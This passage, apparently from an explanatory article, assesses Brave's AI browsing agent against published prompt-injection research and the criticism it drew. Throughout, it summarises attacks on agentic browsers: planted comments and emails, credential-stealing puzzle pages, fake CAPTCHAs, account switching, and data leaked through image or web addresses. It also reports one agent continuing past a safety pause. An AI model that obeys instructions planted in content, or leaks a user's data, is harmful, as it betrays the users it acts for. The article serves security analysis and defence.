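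But the site writes the tool's name and description, and its code determines what the tool does. A dishonest shop could label a tool as a price check and use it to collect whatever the agent entered. An honest site could also pass on an attack. If Reddit offered a tool that returned a thread's comments, the result would include the planted comment from the Comet attack, and the model would still have to recognise it as text to read, not an instruction to follow.

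## What did outside observers say about Brave's approach?

The most serious criticism came months before anyone outside Brave could try the agent. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, wrote about the Comet attack on 25 August 2025, five days after Brave published it. He accepted the findings and said Comet had holes "you can drive a truck through", but he objected that Brave was building the same kind of product. In a shorter note linking to the post, he wrote that Brave's feature "looks doomed to have similar problems".

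The first of Brave's four recommendations was that a browser should separate the user's instructions from the page's contents before sending both to the model. "If only it were that easy!" Willison replied. Instructions and page text reach the model in a single stream, and in nearly three years of attempts nobody had shown a convincing way to make it distinguish between them. Willison expected that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely.

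He did find one research design, CaMeL, credible, and noted that Kaul Sahib had confirmed Brave knew about it. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text can influence it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. Ordinary code then tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that break a policy. Adapting this to a browser would be hard because an agent often has to see a page before it can decide what to click.

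In October, when Brave published its attacks on Comet's screenshots and on Fellou, Willison thought the Fellou case was the worse of the two. He wrote that the ease of such demonstrations helped explain why he remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole". His argument in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) applies most directly to defences like Brave's alignment checker. He wrote that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will keep looking until they find the remaining 1%. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) that solving the problem would take "some new fundamental science of LLMs".

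### Kaul Sahib's reply

Kaul Sahib answered critics on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in the thread *Comet AI browser can get prompt injected from any site*. One commenter accused Brave of believing that model training and checks on the model's output would be enough. Kaul Sahib replied that these measures were "necessary, not sufficient". He argued that a measure that catches 90% of the easy attacks is worth having as long as it isn't the only one.

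Another commenter thought it was a mistake to judge a defense by the share of attacks it blocks. Attackers choose their input, so a designer has to plan for the worst case, not the average. Both points hold within limits. A 90% filter spares many users from crude attacks, but it gives little assurance against someone who can rewrite an attack until it works.

Kaul Sahib put more weight on isolation, which he called "the most important mitigation" Brave had identified. He said the hard part was isolating the agent while keeping it useful. When Brave announced the agent in December, it said the separate profile was meant to protect logins such as those for bank and email accounts.

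Isolation addresses only part of Willison's objection, because it limits what an attacker gains after fooling the model but doesn't stop the model from following the attacker's instructions. One of the Hacker News critics called isolation the best of Brave's proposals but described a way that private data could still leak. Planted text could make the agent include an image in its answer, with private data written into the image's web address. When the browser fetched the image, it would send that data to the attacker's server.

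Willison's view on this point was fairly close to Kaul Sahib's. When OpenAI gave its Atlas browser an optional "logged out mode" in October, Willison called it "very smart" and said he often used the same arrangement with coding agents. He found the logged-in mode scary, which leaves users to judge when the agent is safe. Brave's agent starts logged out, as Willison preferred, but becomes logged in as soon as the user signs in to something.

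### Press coverage of the December test

Most outlets that covered the test in December 2025 repeated Brave's announcement. CyberInsider wrote that isolation "ensures" sensitive session data stays protected even if someone manipulates the AI, which closely follows Brave's statement that the separate profile keeps regular browsing data safe. AlternativeTo's *Brave tests AI browsing mode with opt-in feature flag, isolated profile* (2025) also restated the safeguards. Its readers' comments were more informative. Two welcomed the opt-in design, and one of them promised to leave Brave if that changed.

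Thurrott's coverage of the launch cited recent advice from Gartner, a technology research firm, that its business customers block AI browsers. Gartner had called the browsers a major security risk, with prompt injection among the main threats. As Thurrott reports it, the advice covers AI browsers in general, not Brave's design in particular. Businesses also have more to lose than individual shoppers, because one employee's logins may give access to many customers' records. Thurrott did not assess whether Brave's safeguards would satisfy Gartner, but wrote that the company seemed well aware of the risks.

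Privacy Guides did offer a cautious judgement, writing that AI browsing often compromises security and privacy and that "only time will tell" whether Brave's version is safe enough. None of these outlets reported trying to attack the agent.

### Doubts among privacy-minded users

Readers on the Privacy Guides forum argued about whether a privacy browser should have an AI agent at all. In a thread started on the day of the announcement, one member wanted Brave to remove the agent's code entirely, along with its cryptocurrency features. When another member pressed the point, the critic conceded that a switched-off feature had no "tangible impact" and that the objection was mostly a matter of principle. Others found it ironic that a company selling privacy would adopt a technology with so many known flaws. Brave's supporters argued that the company was the most likely to get this right because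 it had found so many flaws in rival products.

In a second, more technical discussion under the Privacy Guides news article, a defender of Brave argued that an agent behind a flag, in its own profile, created no additional attack surface (the parts of a program that an attacker can try to exploit). A critic replied that the flag does not protect people who turn it on, and that an attacker could make the agent misread a request or leak the session without escaping the profile. The critic added that even unused code carries a small risk, since another flaw might activate it.

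The defender's best argument was that a feature is secure enough for most people if attacking them costs more than it earns. That works for conventional browser exploits, which can be worth millions of dollars, so attackers don't waste them on ordinary users. The critic pointed out that prompt injection needs no such exploit and costs little to use on a large scale. The critic's point seems stronger, since a Reddit comment was enough for a successful attack on Comet.

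Only one participant in the first thread described using the agent in any detail. This tester liked it and compared it to an upgraded deep search. Brave Search's CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, blocked the agent until the tester told it to wait. When the tester asked it to summarise the news from several sites, it returned only headlines. This account describes the agent's usefulness but provides no evidence about its resistance to attack.

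### Trail of Bits and LayerX

Better technical evidence comes from two security companies that attacked other agentic browsers. In January 2026, Trail of Bits blamed inadequate isolation for its successful attacks on several products. It did not name the products because the vendors had declined to coordinate disclosure, and nothing indicates that Brave's was among them. Trail of Bits describes browsers that automatically reuse the user's cookies for the agent's requests, which Brave's separate profile is meant to prevent.

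The attacks still help show what isolation can do. The last column below shows how they would apply to Brave's published design and is not based on a test.

| Attack by Trail of Bits | What happened | Likely effect of a new isolated profile |
|---|---|---|
| Planting false information | The agent named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon | Little or none |
| Leaking the conversation | The agent put chat data into a web address and opened it | Little or none |
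| Reading a logged-in site | The agent fetched private data from another site and leaked it | Blocks the attack until the user signs in there |
| Switching accounts | The agent silently logged the user in to the attacker's account | Protects the main profile, but not the agent's own |

The account-switching attack is a particular concern for Brave because its agent profile persists between sessions. If a hostile page logged the agent in to an attacker's account on a shopping site, the user might later enter an address there without noticing whose account it was.

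As one short-term remedy, Trail of Bits recommended running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance that cannot use the user's logins. Brave had released something close to this a month earlier, and the recommendation is the best independent support for Brave's central design choice. Trail of Bits also acknowledged that such an agent is much less convenient because it cannot use the services where the user is already logged in. Asking the user to log in again restores some of that convenience but adds friction.

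Trail of Bits' longer-term proposal is much stricter. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content had entered the conversation. With one site on the list, the agent could send requests only to that site, and with two or more it could send none. Brave could hardly adopt this rule as written, because the agent could no longer compare prices across shops, which is one of Brave's main examples of what the agent is for. Trail of Bits said the idea needed more research.

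LayerX, a browser security company, tested named products in an attack it published in June 2026. It built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Agents that gave those answers began to act as if real-world rules no longer applied. The last step sent them to a code repository where the user was logged in. They copied login credentials from a file that LayerX had prepared for the test, then handed them over.

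All six products failed: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude plugin for Chrome. Brave was not one of the six. OpenAI fixed the flaw, while LayerX recorded Anthropic's patch as failed and Perplexity's response as "closed / ignored". The other three companies did not respond.

LayerX didn't test Brave, and Trail of Bits apparently didn't either, so their results are only indirect evidence about its design. In a new agent profile, the LayerX puzzle would probably have led to a sign-in page. If the user had signed in to the repository there, the outcome would have depended on Brave's models. Because the user had asked the agent to win the game, a fooled task model could describe copying the credentials as the final move, and the alignment checker might accept that. The Claude plugin's failure is also relevant because Brave cites Claude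 Sonnet as a model trained to resist injection. LayerX recommended requiring confirmation before an agent reads anything in a logged-in account, which would not depend on a model detecting the trick.

### Brave's commercial interest and Perplexity's account

Brave benefits when rival browsers look unsafe. On his website, Kaul Sahib describes privacy and ad blocking as the main reason people use Brave, and his page on the prompt injection research lists ten articles and posts about it. The list includes both of Willison's pieces, although in the first he argues that nobody can safely build what Brave is building. An Android Authority columnist wrote in *I refuse to install ChatGPT's new web browser* (2025) that Brave had "a vested interest" in seeing Comet and Atlas fail, but that this did not disqualify its research.

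The best check on Brave's findings comes from auditors hired by Perplexity. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes tests from April 2025, three months before Brave reported its attack. The auditors built several web pages that made Comet send the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user asked for a summary. One page was disguised as a CAPTCHA and included a promise to discard the data immediately. Another carried a fake system warning with accidental spelling mistakes. The agent recognised the warning as a fraud only after the auditors corrected the spelling, which would be hard to anticipate when writing a filter.

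Perplexity describes its own security more favourably than Brave does. Its security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet Brave found a very similar weakness in July, and Chaikin and Kaul Sahib reported that Perplexity's later fixes were also incomplete. Polley may be right that Perplexity closed the specific gaps the auditors found, but the July attack suggests that closing them did not stop new variants. The audit supports Brave on that broader question.

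### The claim of influence on ChatGPT Atlas

Kaul Sahib also says that OpenAI implemented "several of our security recommendations" in Atlas, but he doesn't say which. Brave published its recommendations two months before Atlas came out, so OpenAI could have used them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) doesn't mention Brave, but it lists safeguards that resemble two of the recommendations. The agent pauses on sensitive sites, such as banking sites, unless the user is watching, and the user can run it logged out.

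OpenAI had other sources for these ideas, including its own earlier work. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* noted that OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Agent ran in an isolated browser in the cloud. Willison called the logged-out mode an established pattern. Atlas was arguably a step away from Brave's advice on isolation, because it brought the agent into the browser where users keep their logins and made the logged-out mode optional. Willison also tested the pause on GitHub and on a banking site, and both times the agent carried on after he switched to another application.

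OpenAI came closer to Brave's advice on confirmations. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), the company said it had designed its agents to ask before certain actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Brave had recommended in August that agents ask before sending email, but did not require this in its own agent. Brave may have influenced OpenAI's design, though any company thinking about what an agent might do wrong could have reached the same rule.

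The two companies agree more clearly about the underlying problem. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" at the launch of Atlas, and OpenAI wrote in the December post that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to attack its own agent and look for weaknesses. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then retrained the agent against the new attacks.

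Outsiders can no longer compare Kaul Sahib's claim with OpenAI's Atlas browser. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work*, OpenAI gave users about 30 days' notice that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026), the company was moving the agentic features into a new ChatGPT desktop app.
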